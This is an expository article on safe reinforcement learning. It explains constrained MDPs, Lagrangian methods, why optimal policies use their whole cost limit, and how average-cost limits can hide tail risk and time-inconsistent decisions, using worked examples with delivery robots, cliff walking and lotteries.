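# Why optimal policies in safe reinforcement learning can be unsafe, and what happens to their constraints when the environment changes

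## How safe reinforcement learning states its problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the cost, which represents damage or danger. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a fixed limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models among the field's uses.

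*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated task called Run, in which a car, a drone or a four-legged robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries. It incurs a cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a standard collection of test tasks, has a version with only the speed limit, where the cost is 1 on each step above the limit and 0 otherwise. In both tasks, a robot can earn more reward by exceeding the speed limit, but it then incurs a cost.

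### The constrained Markov decision process

At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$, such as its position, speed and joint angles, and takes an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

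Every step yields a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. To add them up over a long run, researchers use a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The expected return of a policy, and its expected cost, are

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

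The expectation averages over the starting state, the chance events in the environment and the policy's own random choices. With a cost limit $d$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

This model is a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. A policy is feasible if its expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ is at most $d$. Its slack is $d-J_c(\pi)$, and the constraint is active when the slack is zero. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) call a feasible policy "safe" in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, as does much of the field.

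With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 1 on every step adds up to a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, so a cost limit of $d=5$ lets the robot spend 5% of its discounted time outside the lane. The limit doesn't determine how that time is distributed, since a brief excursion in every run and a long one in a few runs can add up to the same total.

Experiments usually check a slightly different quantity from the one the theorems bound. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, describes a limit on expected discounted cost as the most widely adopted formulation. Its constraint must hold from every starting state, which is stricter than the usual average over starting states. In its tests, though, a policy counts as safe when its undiscounted cost per episode (one run from start to finish), averaged over 128 episodes and across starting states, stays below 25.

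### Occupancy measures and the linear program

As functions of the policy, $J_r$ and $J_c$ are awkward. A different action in one state changes which states come up later, and the effects compound. The way round this is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big].$$

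Here $p_k(s,a)$ is the probability that a robot following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $k$ and takes action $a$ there. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to one (some texts, among them the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation*, leave it out). Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write both totals in these terms:

$$J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

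Each is now a plain weighted sum of the shares. What remains is to say which shares are possible. A robot cannot spend time in a state without starting there or arriving from somewhere, so the shares must balance. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, then for every state

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),\qquad \rho\ge 0.$$

These conditions are also linear. Any $\rho$ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, given by $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$ in the states the policy reaches and by any choice of actions elsewhere. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a convex body with flat faces. The cost limit adds one more linear constraint, and the occupancy measures that satisfy it also form a polytope, as *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

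Maximising a linear quantity over a polytope is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this reformulation to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Its practical use is limited because it needs the transition probabilities and a list of all states and actions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as efficient only for moderate numbers of states and actions. The reformulation is more useful for theory. Because the set is convex, any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose reward and cost are the same mixture of the original two policies' rewards and costs. Several proofs use this fact, including the proof that the best policy has no slack when more reward requires more risk.

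The linear program also shows that the best policy need only depend on the current state, but may have to randomise. Suppose the robot chooses once, at the start, between a careful gait with reward 60 and cost 2 and a fast gait with reward 100 and cost 10, and the cost limit is 4. Always choosing the fast gait exceeds the limit, while always choosing the careful gait earns less reward than the limit allows. If the robot picks the fast gait with probability $p$, its expected cost is $2+8p$, so the best feasible choice is $p=1/4$, with an expected reward of 70.

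### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Robots have continuous states and dynamics that nobody knows exactly, so in practice engineers rarely solve the linear program. The common alternative is to charge the policy for cost. Take a number $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and form

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising this over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. At the optimum, it equals the reward gained by raising the cost limit by one unit. In the two-gait example, raising the limit from 4 to 5 raises $p$ from 1/4 to 3/8 and the reward from 70 to 75, so the optimal $\lambda$ is 5.

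The method then searches for the value of $\lambda$ that minimises the objective's maximum over policies. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman proved that under appropriate conditions there is no duality gap, meaning that this search gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem. A common sufficient condition, called Slater's condition, is that at least one policy stays strictly within the limit.

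The economics survey names PPO-Lagrangian as the dominant method in practice. It builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update of the policy small. Training goes round a loop. The current policy, a neural network, runs in the simulator for a batch of episodes. Two further networks estimate how much reward and how much cost will follow from each state. PPO then shifts the policy towards actions that do better than average on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Finally the algorithm adjusts the price,

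$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\beta\,(\hat J_c-d)\},$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the measured cost and $\beta$ a small step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it has slack.

This method is easy to add to existing code, which explains much of its popularity, but it can oscillate. The penalty weight keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling, so it tends to overshoot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this and points to a remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who damped the oscillations by adding correction terms used in industrial controllers.

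*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) infers from the absence of a duality gap that the method converges to the optimal policy given infinite data. Liu and colleagues state only that the iterates converge to a local solution, under conditions on the learning rates and the noise. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, because a zero gap means that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value, which doesn't guarantee that gradient steps on a neural network will reach it.

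Even the correct Lagrange multiplier may not single out a feasible policy. With a multiplier of 5, the careful gait scores $60-5\times 2=50$ and the fast gait scores $100-5\times 10=50$. A learner maximising this score therefore has no reason to prefer the mixture that runs fast one time in four, which meets the cost limit of 4, to running fast every time, which has a cost of 10. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that optimising a fixed weighting of reward and cost is not generally equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Chow and colleagues also note that a Lagrangian method is safe only asymptotically, with little assurance about the policies it runs during training.

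### Four meanings of "safe"

So far "safe" has meant safe on average, $J_c(\pi)\le d$. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, then $J_c$ is essentially the discounted probability of failure. $J_c$ can therefore understate the risk of a catastrophe, because later failures count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 100 counts for only about 0.37 of a crash, so a policy could meet a limit of 0.01 and still crash in 2.7% of runs, if those crashes came at step 100 or later.

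A stricter reading is that the total cost must stay within the limit in every episode. Wachi and colleagues write this as a condition with probability one:

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big]=1.$$

The two-gait policy fails this requirement because a quarter of its episodes cost 10. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a similar example, in which the damage varies widely from episode to episode. Engineers often settle for a softer version, in which the system must avoid every unsafe state for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, although a suitable cost limit can imply it. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so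 holding that expected number to 0.01 keeps at least 99% of episodes free of unsafe steps. But a policy can meet the 99% requirement and still exceed the cost limit. If it enters the unsafe region in 1% of episodes and spends 50 steps there each time, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, which is fifty times the limit.

Safety can also mean a condition at every step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it as $h(s_t)\le 0$ for all $t$, where $h$ is a function that is positive exactly in the unsafe states. This suits quantities for which a single violation is unacceptable, such as motor torque that can wreck a joint, the altitude of a drone, or a single dose of a drug. Wachi and colleagues show that staying within a per-episode cost limit is equivalent to keeping $c_t\le\eta_t$ at every step, where $\eta_t$ is the unused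 part of the limit, rescaled for discounting, so that $\eta_0=d$ and $\eta_{t+1}=(\eta_t-c_t)/\gamma$. They also note that requiring conditions to hold with probability one usually lowers the reward.

The remaining meaning concerns the environment. All the formulas above contain the transition probabilities $P$, usually without displaying them. The balance equations for the occupancy measure contain them too, so the same policy under a different $P$ has a different occupancy measure and a different expected cost. Such differences are common. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, mention gaps between simulator and reality and environments that drift over time. Robust methods respond by naming an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of environments that might turn up. For safety the requirement becomes

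$$J_c(\pi;P)\le d\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{U}.$$

The standard problem has no such clause. Its constraint covers the average cost, in the training environment, and nothing else.

Four kinds of evidence help show how far a policy that meets this constraint is also safe in the other senses. Proofs hold for every constrained MDP that satisfies their assumptions, but those often include a finite set of states or an exactly optimal policy, and a trained neural network is at best close to optimal. Simulation experiments test trained networks directly and can repeat a test under many altered conditions, though each altered environment is still a model that somebody wrote. Tests on physical systems use the real environment instead, but they usually involve fewer runs and follow the theory less closely. Mestres and colleagues, for example, moved policies from simulation to a humanoid robot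 and a small drone without retraining, and acknowledge that these experiments do not meet some assumptions of their own theorems. Experiments with language models apply the same formalism to text. In Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, the reward scores how helpful an answer is and the cost scores how harmful it is. Both scores come from models trained on human judgements, which can themselves be wrong.

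## Proofs that the best policy uses the whole cost limit

A constrained MDP limits a policy's average cost in the training environment. The protection this gives in other environments depends partly on the policy's slack, which is how far its cost falls below the limit. In most problems researchers study, the best policy has no slack. The proof is short and uses the convexity of the set of occupancy measures.

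### Tempting problems

Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best feasible policy, and a problem tempting if such a policy exists. Every tempting policy must break the cost limit, because no feasible policy can earn more than the best feasible one. The Run task, where speeding earns extra reward, is tempting unless the cost limit is loose enough to allow constant speeding.

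Raising the limit can remove the temptation. If no single step costs more than $C$, the discounted total is at most $C/(1-\gamma)$, and every policy is feasible under any limit at or above that value. (Liu and colleagues give the condition as a limit above the largest one-step cost, which is too low when costs add up over many steps.)

Liu and colleagues point out that papers on safe reinforcement learning rarely discuss non-tempting problems, because ordinary reinforcement learning already solves them. Maximising reward and ignoring the cost still produces a feasible policy. The theorem below therefore covers most of the tasks the field works on.

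### The theorem and its proof

Fan and colleagues prove the theorem for problems with finitely many states and actions, over all policies that depend only on the current state. They assume that at least one policy is feasible, and that no policy that maximises reward while ignoring cost is feasible. Then every optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the constrained problem satisfies $J_c(\pi^*)=d$. In a finite problem, the second assumption holds exactly when the problem is tempting.

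The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ has some slack, so that $J_c(\pi^*)<d$. Since the problem is tempting, there is also a policy $\pi_T$ with more reward than $\pi^*$ and a cost above $d$. Now mix their occupancy measures, with weight $\alpha$ on the tempting policy:

$$\rho_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{\pi^*}+\alpha\,\rho_{\pi_T}.$$

By convexity, this mixture is the occupancy measure of some policy $\pi_\alpha$, with

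$$J_r(\pi_\alpha)=(1-\alpha)J_r(\pi^*)+\alpha J_r(\pi_T),\qquad J_c(\pi_\alpha)=(1-\alpha)J_c(\pi^*)+\alpha J_c(\pi_T).$$

The reward of $\pi_\alpha$ exceeds that of $\pi^*$ for every $\alpha>0$. Its cost stays within the limit as long as

$$\alpha\le\frac{d-J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_T)-J_c(\pi^*)}.$$

The numerator is the slack of $\pi^*$, which is positive by assumption, and the denominator is also positive, so some positive $\alpha$ meets the condition. The corresponding policy is feasible and earns more than $\pi^*$. This contradicts the optimality of $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ has no slack.

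This argument doesn't depend on how much more reward the tempting policy earns. Even if that policy earns only slightly more reward at a hundred times the cost, the optimal policy still uses the whole cost limit.

Liu and colleagues prove the same result with a coin toss. At the start of each episode the robot tosses a biased coin, follows $\pi_T$ for the whole episode with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise follows $\pi^*$. This proof doesn't require a finite number of states, but the robot must remember the toss, so they enlarge the set of policies with an extra variable that stores the result. In a finite problem the robot doesn't need this memory, because a policy that depends only on the current state has the same occupancy measure as the mixture. The equality, like the constraint, applies only to the average over episodes.

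### A direct route and a detour

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes to its destination. The direct route earns a reward of 10 and has a collision risk of 0.04. The detour earns 6 and has no collision risk. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.01.

Always taking the detour is feasible and leaves a slack of 0.01. Always taking the direct route earns more but breaks the limit. If the robot takes the direct route with probability $\alpha$, its expected reward is $6+4\alpha$ and its expected cost is $0.04\alpha$. The largest feasible value is $\alpha=0.01/0.04=0.25$, which is the bound in the proof. The best policy therefore takes the direct route on a quarter of its trips, with an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 0.01, equal to the limit.

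The Lagrange multiplier is 100, because raising the limit by 0.001 lets the robot take the direct route on another 2.5% of trips, which adds 0.1 to its reward.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) prove in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that loosening the cost limit never lowers the best achievable reward. They also prove that the curve of best reward against the limit is concave, so each further loosening of the same size adds no more reward than the one before, and that the Lagrange multiplier is the curve's slope. For the delivery robot, the best reward is $6+100d$ for a limit $d$ up to 0.04 and 10 for any higher limit.

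The concavity of the curve also shows why the best policy for a tempting problem has no slack. If it had slack, it would still be feasible under a slightly stricter limit, so the curve would be flat just below $d$. A concave curve that is flat there cannot rise later, so no looser limit would bring more reward, and the problem would not be tempting.

If a policy uses the whole cost limit, any rise in its expected cost breaks the constraint. If the risk on the direct route turns out to be 0.044 instead of 0.04, the optimal policy has an expected cost of 0.011 and is no longer feasible. A robot that always takes the detour would still have a cost of zero.

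### When the best policy keeps some slack

The most obvious exception is a problem that isn't tempting. With a limit of 0.05, the robot takes the direct route every time at a cost of 0.04, leaving 0.01 of the limit unused. Ties in reward are another exception. If the detour also earned 10, the robot could always take it or mix in a few direct trips. All of these policies would be optimal, but only some would use the whole limit.

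The proof also fails if the robot cannot randomise. The delivery robot then has only two deterministic policies, the direct route and the detour. The direct route is infeasible, so the detour is optimal. It earns 1 unit of reward less than the best mixture, and the slack rises from zero to 0.01, which is the whole limit.

People often have good reasons to rule out randomness. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on expected cost is harder than solving the linear program. It is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. McMahan's algorithm approximates the optimum to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

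How far below the cost limit the best deterministic policy stays depends on how many deterministic policies there are. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) explains that in a problem with finitely many states and actions, these policies produce only finitely many pairs of reward and cost. Randomised policies fill in everything between those points, which is their convex hull. The gap below the limit can be large when there are only two points, as in the delivery example, but with thousands of states there may be a deterministic policy very close to the limit.

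*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a theorem by Feinberg and Shwartz showing that, with one constraint and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions.

Measurements suggest that giving up this randomness sometimes loses little reward. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) compares deterministic and randomised policies in problems where the decision-maker cannot see the true state and must act on a belief about it. In rocksample, a standard test problem, the deterministic policy came within 1% of the randomised policy's reward from at least 80% of the starting beliefs. In other settings the losses were substantially larger. According to the same paper, deterministic policies are often preferred in medical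 decision-making even when they are suboptimal.

In many continuous problems, ruling out randomised policies doesn't change which combinations of reward and cost are achievable. Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove this for problems in which no single state ever has a positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. Roughly speaking, a deterministic policy can use the randomness in the state instead of choosing at random. For example, a delivery robot whose starting position varies continuously by a few millimetres could take the direct route whenever it starts in the leftmost quarter of that range. Its choice would then be a fixed function of its position, and it would still use the whole cost limit.

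A neural network of a given size can represent only some policies. Fan and colleagues show that if these include one that attains the true constrained optimum, then every best policy among them has zero slack. Otherwise, zero slack is not guaranteed. For example, if the delivery robot's controller can set the probability of the direct route only in steps of 0.2, its best feasible setting is 0.2, with a cost of 0.008 and a slack of 0.002.

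Liu and colleagues argue that in most environments the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set even without the coin toss, so some policy has a cost of exactly $d$. This seems too weak to support their conclusion, since the policy at the limit need not be the best one. As an engineer adjusts a controller from the detour towards the direct route, the intermediate settings might produce a hesitant path that is both slower and riskier than the detour. The detour could then be the best feasible policy, even though its cost is below $d$. The proof needs convexity, which rules out this kind of drop in reward. Fan and colleagues do not claim that every optimum among a network's policies lies at the limit.

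### A cost limit of zero

When the cost limit is zero, the theorem is still true but uninformative. Costs are never negative, so every feasible policy has a cost of exactly zero and no slack. The delivery robot must always take the detour, which puts it exactly at its cost limit even though it takes no risk in the training environment.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the cost limit should be zero wherever a violation would be catastrophic. An expected cost of zero means the policy enters an unsafe state with probability zero. A positive limit, such as the 25 common in Safety Gymnasium tasks, permits some violations. They consider positive limits suitable for things like wear or battery use, where a moderate amount does no harm.

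A cost limit of zero is difficult for existing algorithms. Wagner and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods tend to produce unsafe policies when the penalty is small and policies that barely attempt the task when it is large. They also give a small example in which Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a widely used method, gets stuck. A robot can move from one state to a second, where one action is safe and the other sometimes incurs a cost. The best policy is to move on and take the safe action. But while the robot still sometimes takes the risky action, CPO changes the policy in the way that reduces cost fastest, which includes making the robot less likely to move on. The robot never becomes more likely to move on than it was at the start of training, so it never earns the full reward.

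Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve reward at the same time. In finite problems where a zero-cost policy exists, an idealised version of the method converges to zero cost and to the highest reward available at that cost.

### The edge of a limit and the edge of a cliff

Slack is a different quantity from physical distance to danger, so a policy with no slack need not keep a robot at the edge of a hazard. The delivery robot has no slack, yet it takes a route where nothing can go wrong on three-quarters of its trips.

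Cliff Walking, a well-known exercise in the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, shows the opposite case. A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid, 12 cells wide and 4 high, and has to reach the bottom-right corner. The cells between the two corners are a cliff. Each move earns $-1$, and stepping onto one of the cliff cells earns $-100$ and sends the robot back to the start. The optimal policy takes the robot up one row, right along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal in 13 moves.

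The cliff-walking task has no cost limit, because the penalty for falling is part of the reward. Suppose an engineer adds a cost of 1 per fall and a limit of 0.01. In the textbook's version every move succeeds, so a robot on the optimal path never falls and uses none of the limit. The problem also isn't tempting, because no policy that breaks the limit earns more reward. Yet the robot spends nearly the whole journey in cells next to the drop.

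That closeness matters once the robot makes mistakes. During learning, the robot in the textbook picks a random action on 10% of its moves to explore. One random action in four is a step down, so the robot has a 2.5% chance of falling on each cell beside the cliff, and it falls on roughly one attempt in five. Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the values of the best policy regardless of how the robot explores, learns the path along the edge, so the robot keeps falling off. Another algorithm, Sarsa, takes the exploration into account and learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Sarsa earns more reward during learning, even though its path would be worse for a robot that never explored. Walking one row higher takes only two extra moves, so with a penalty of 100 for falling, the edge is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 2% chance of falling. If the robot gradually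 stops exploring, both algorithms arrive at the path along the edge.

Changes in the environment have a similar effect. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) has a version of the task in which the robot sometimes slips to a neighbouring cell. The optimal policy still takes the robot along the cliff under the training environment's slip probabilities, but tends to keep it away under the worst probabilities in the uncertainty set. In the version in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026), the chance of slipping depends on the weather. The path along the edge is fairly safe on a clear day, but ice on six cells near the cliff makes it risky, and a detour through the upper rows is often better.

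Slack is how much the expected cost can rise before the policy breaks its constraint. The robot's distance from the cliff affects how much that cost rises when the robot slips or the ground changes. A policy with plenty of slack can lose all of it at once if it keeps the robot near a danger, while a policy with no slack that keeps the robot farther away may go only slightly over its limit after the same change.

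### Slack as lost reward, or the limit as a weakness

Fan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues draw nearly opposite lessons from the theorem. For Fan and colleagues, slack is often reward that the algorithm has failed to collect. They note that standard algorithms often settle well inside the limit, and they calculate what this costs. Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of reward and cost, that is, the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises each of them fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, a policy with a small slack $m$ can use up a fraction $\beta$ of it and gain approximately

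$$\beta\,m\,\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}$$

in reward. For the delivery robot the last factor is 100, the Lagrange multiplier. If the robot takes the direct route on 10% of its trips, it has a cost of 0.004 and a slack of 0.006, and using half of that slack earns it another 0.3. If the gradients don't point in broadly the same direction, using up slack in this way brings no such gain.

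Their algorithm, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient, changes the policy's parameters at each step in the direction

$$\Big(g_r-\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c\Big)-\eta\,(J_c-d)\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|}.$$

The part in large brackets is the reward gradient with its component along the cost gradient removed. It raises reward while leaving cost unchanged, to a first approximation. The remaining part, whose strength $\eta$ the engineer chooses, moves the cost towards the limit. It lowers the cost when the cost is above the limit, as any safe method would, and raises it in proportion to the slack when the cost is below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian never pushes the cost up in this way, because its Lagrange multiplier on cost cannot fall below zero.

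Fan and colleagues prove that under this update the cost converges to $d$, whether it starts above or below $d$. They assume exact gradients, an exactly known cost, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a cost gradient that is never zero. They don't extend the claim to the practical version, which estimates the cost using a neural network and a batch of episodes.

The convergence theorem doesn't assume that the problem is tempting. Suppose the direct route earned 5 instead of 10, so that the detour was better in every respect. A robot that began with some direct trips would still be pushed towards a cost of 0.01. It would end up earning 5.75 instead of 6 and colliding on one trip in a hundred. An engineer would therefore need to know that the problem is tempting before using the method.

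The experimental evidence is thin. Fan and colleagues compared their algorithm with two others, CRPO and ESPO, on one navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium. Their algorithm earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two had costs well below it. Fan and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a general ranking. Their main measure of success is the distance between the measured cost and the limit, so a policy slightly over the limit scores the same as one equally far under it.

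Liu and colleagues see the same result as a vulnerability. When a policy is already at the limit, any disturbance that raises its expected cost makes it infeasible. Their other result, that every tempting policy is infeasible, makes the failure harder to notice. If false observations lead the robot to earn more than the constrained optimum, it must have broken the limit, but an operator who watches only the reward would think it was doing unusually well.

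The disagreement is about what happens after training. Fan and colleagues assume that the robot will face the environment in which the algorithm measured its cost, and that expected cost is the right measure of safety. On those assumptions, slack provides no protection, and leaving it unused is a waste whenever using it would increase reward. Liu and colleagues also keep the dynamics, rewards and costs fixed, but they let the robot's observations differ from the true state, as with a faulty sensor. Slack then becomes useful because the robot behaves differently from the policy whose cost the algorithm measured.

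The theorem doesn't determine whether a given change will raise the cost, or by how much. If the risk on the direct route fell to 0.03, the delivery robot's cost would drop to 0.0075 and it would have slack again. The theorem's Lagrange multiplier does give the reward lost by adding a safety margin. A margin of 0.002 would reduce this robot's reward by 0.2 and keep the policy feasible until the risk on the direct route reached 0.05.

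## Proofs that a policy can be safe on average and unsafe in a given state or episode

In a tempting problem, the best policy's expected cost equals the limit, but very different sets of episodes can have that expected cost. Suppose the limit is 1, and 99% of a robot's episodes have cost 0 while 1% have cost 100. The expected cost is $0.01\times 100=1$, so the policy is feasible, even though one episode in a hundred has a cost 100 times the limit. *SteinGate* (2026) objects to expected-cost limits because they let a policy offset rare catastrophes with many uneventful runs.

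The limit on average cost also limits how often such episodes can occur. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction $1/k$ of episodes can have a cost of $k$ times the limit or more. With a limit of 1, at most 1% of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. The robot above reaches this bound exactly, so the average alone cannot support a stronger guarantee.

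A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may still limit only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs during learning meets the cost limit on average. The probability refers to the randomness of the learning process, and a single episode can still exceed the limit.

Trained policies can meet a cost limit on average and still far exceed it in their worst episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) ran trained policies for 100 episodes each on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, and averaged the cost of the ten worst episodes. On PointGoal1, a navigation task among hazards, policies trained with CPO had an average cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. On PointPush1, the paper's own method averaged 20 overall and 204 in the worst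 tenth. The paper's headline result, that five standard algorithms had worst-tenth costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, is weaker evidence because every algorithm except CPO also exceeded the limit on average. CPO's policies also earned a reward of only 2.9 on PointGoal1, where three other algorithms earned about 25, and the paper's own method earned roughly zero on PointPush1.

### Haviv's example

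An expected cost averages over the different states that one starting state can lead to (and, for a language model, over different prompts), which affects decisions in an odd way.

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle that a policy that is best from the starting state is also best from every state it leads to. In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv showed with an example that this can fail once expected cost is limited. Chong, Miller and Adaska reproduce the example, including its numbers, in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

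A process starts in state $x$ and moves with equal probability to state $y$ or to chain 1, a group of states that it never leaves. In $y$ the decision-maker picks action $a$, which leads to chain 2 and a reward of 10 per step, or action $b$, which leads to chain 3 and a reward of 20 per step. Each chain contains some bad states. The long-run share of time that the process spends in bad states must not exceed 0.125 in expectation. That share is 0.2 in chain 1 and 0.1 in chain 3.

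For a process that starts in $y$, action $b$ is clearly right. It earns twice as much, and 0.1 is within the limit. For a process that starts in $x$, the same choice gives an expected share of

$$0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.1=0.15,$$

which breaks the limit, so the decision-maker has to take $a$. Nothing about $y$ or its consequences differs between the two cases. By the time the process is in $y$, chain 1 is out of reach, yet its bad states still rule out $b$. Control theorists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the plan that is best at the outset is not the one its maker would choose on reaching $y$.

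Chong and colleagues explain the result with what they call residual slackness. Let $p$ be the probability of reaching $y$ and $m$ the expected cost on the other branches. The total stays within the limit $d$ if the cost from $y$ onwards is at most

$$d_y=d+\frac{1-p}{p}\,(d-m).$$

In Haviv's example $p=0.5$ and $m=0.2$, so $d_y=0.125-0.075=0.05$. Chain 1 has used up 0.075 of what $y$ would otherwise have, and chain 3, at 0.1, no longer fits. The optimal plan is still the best one in $y$ under the limit $d_y$, because any better choice within $d_y$ could replace it without breaking the overall limit. In this weaker form Bellman's principle survives. (The general theorem in the paper has conditions that Haviv's example doesn't satisfy, since they require the same long-run reward, net of priced cost, in every chain. The replacement argument doesn't need them.)

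Haviv preferred to require that the long-run share stay within the limit with probability one. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* finds the two kinds of constraint equivalent for certain classes of problem, but in many others the feasible and optimal policies differ. In Haviv's own example, no policy satisfies the stricter constraint, because half of all runs end in chain 1 whatever the decision-maker does. Chong and colleagues therefore propose constraining only what a decision can affect, which here means chains 2 and 3. This permits $b$ but also lets the overall share rise to 0.15, so the proposal is better suited to judging the decision in $y$ than to limiting total harm.

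### Squander or save

The residual limit can also be looser than the original one. If the other branches have costs below $d$, the difference $d-m$ is positive, and the factor $(1-p)/p$ that multiplies it grows as $y$ becomes rarer. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery player who wants to keep the chance of going broke below 0.3. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives a full set of payoffs, with a 0.1 chance of winning.

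| Lottery | Choice | Reward | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander the money | 50 | 1 |
| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | Buy a yacht anyway | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 0.2 |

A player who loses and saves has a 0.2 chance of going broke, so the residual limit after a win is $0.3+9\times 0.1=1.2$. Since no probability exceeds 1, this places no limit on a winner. Squandering after a win and saving after a loss is feasible, even though every winner then goes broke. The overall chance of going broke is $0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.2=0.28$, and the expected reward is 14, the highest for any plan with one fixed action in each state. Chow and Pavone give saving in both cases as the optimum, but it earns only 12.

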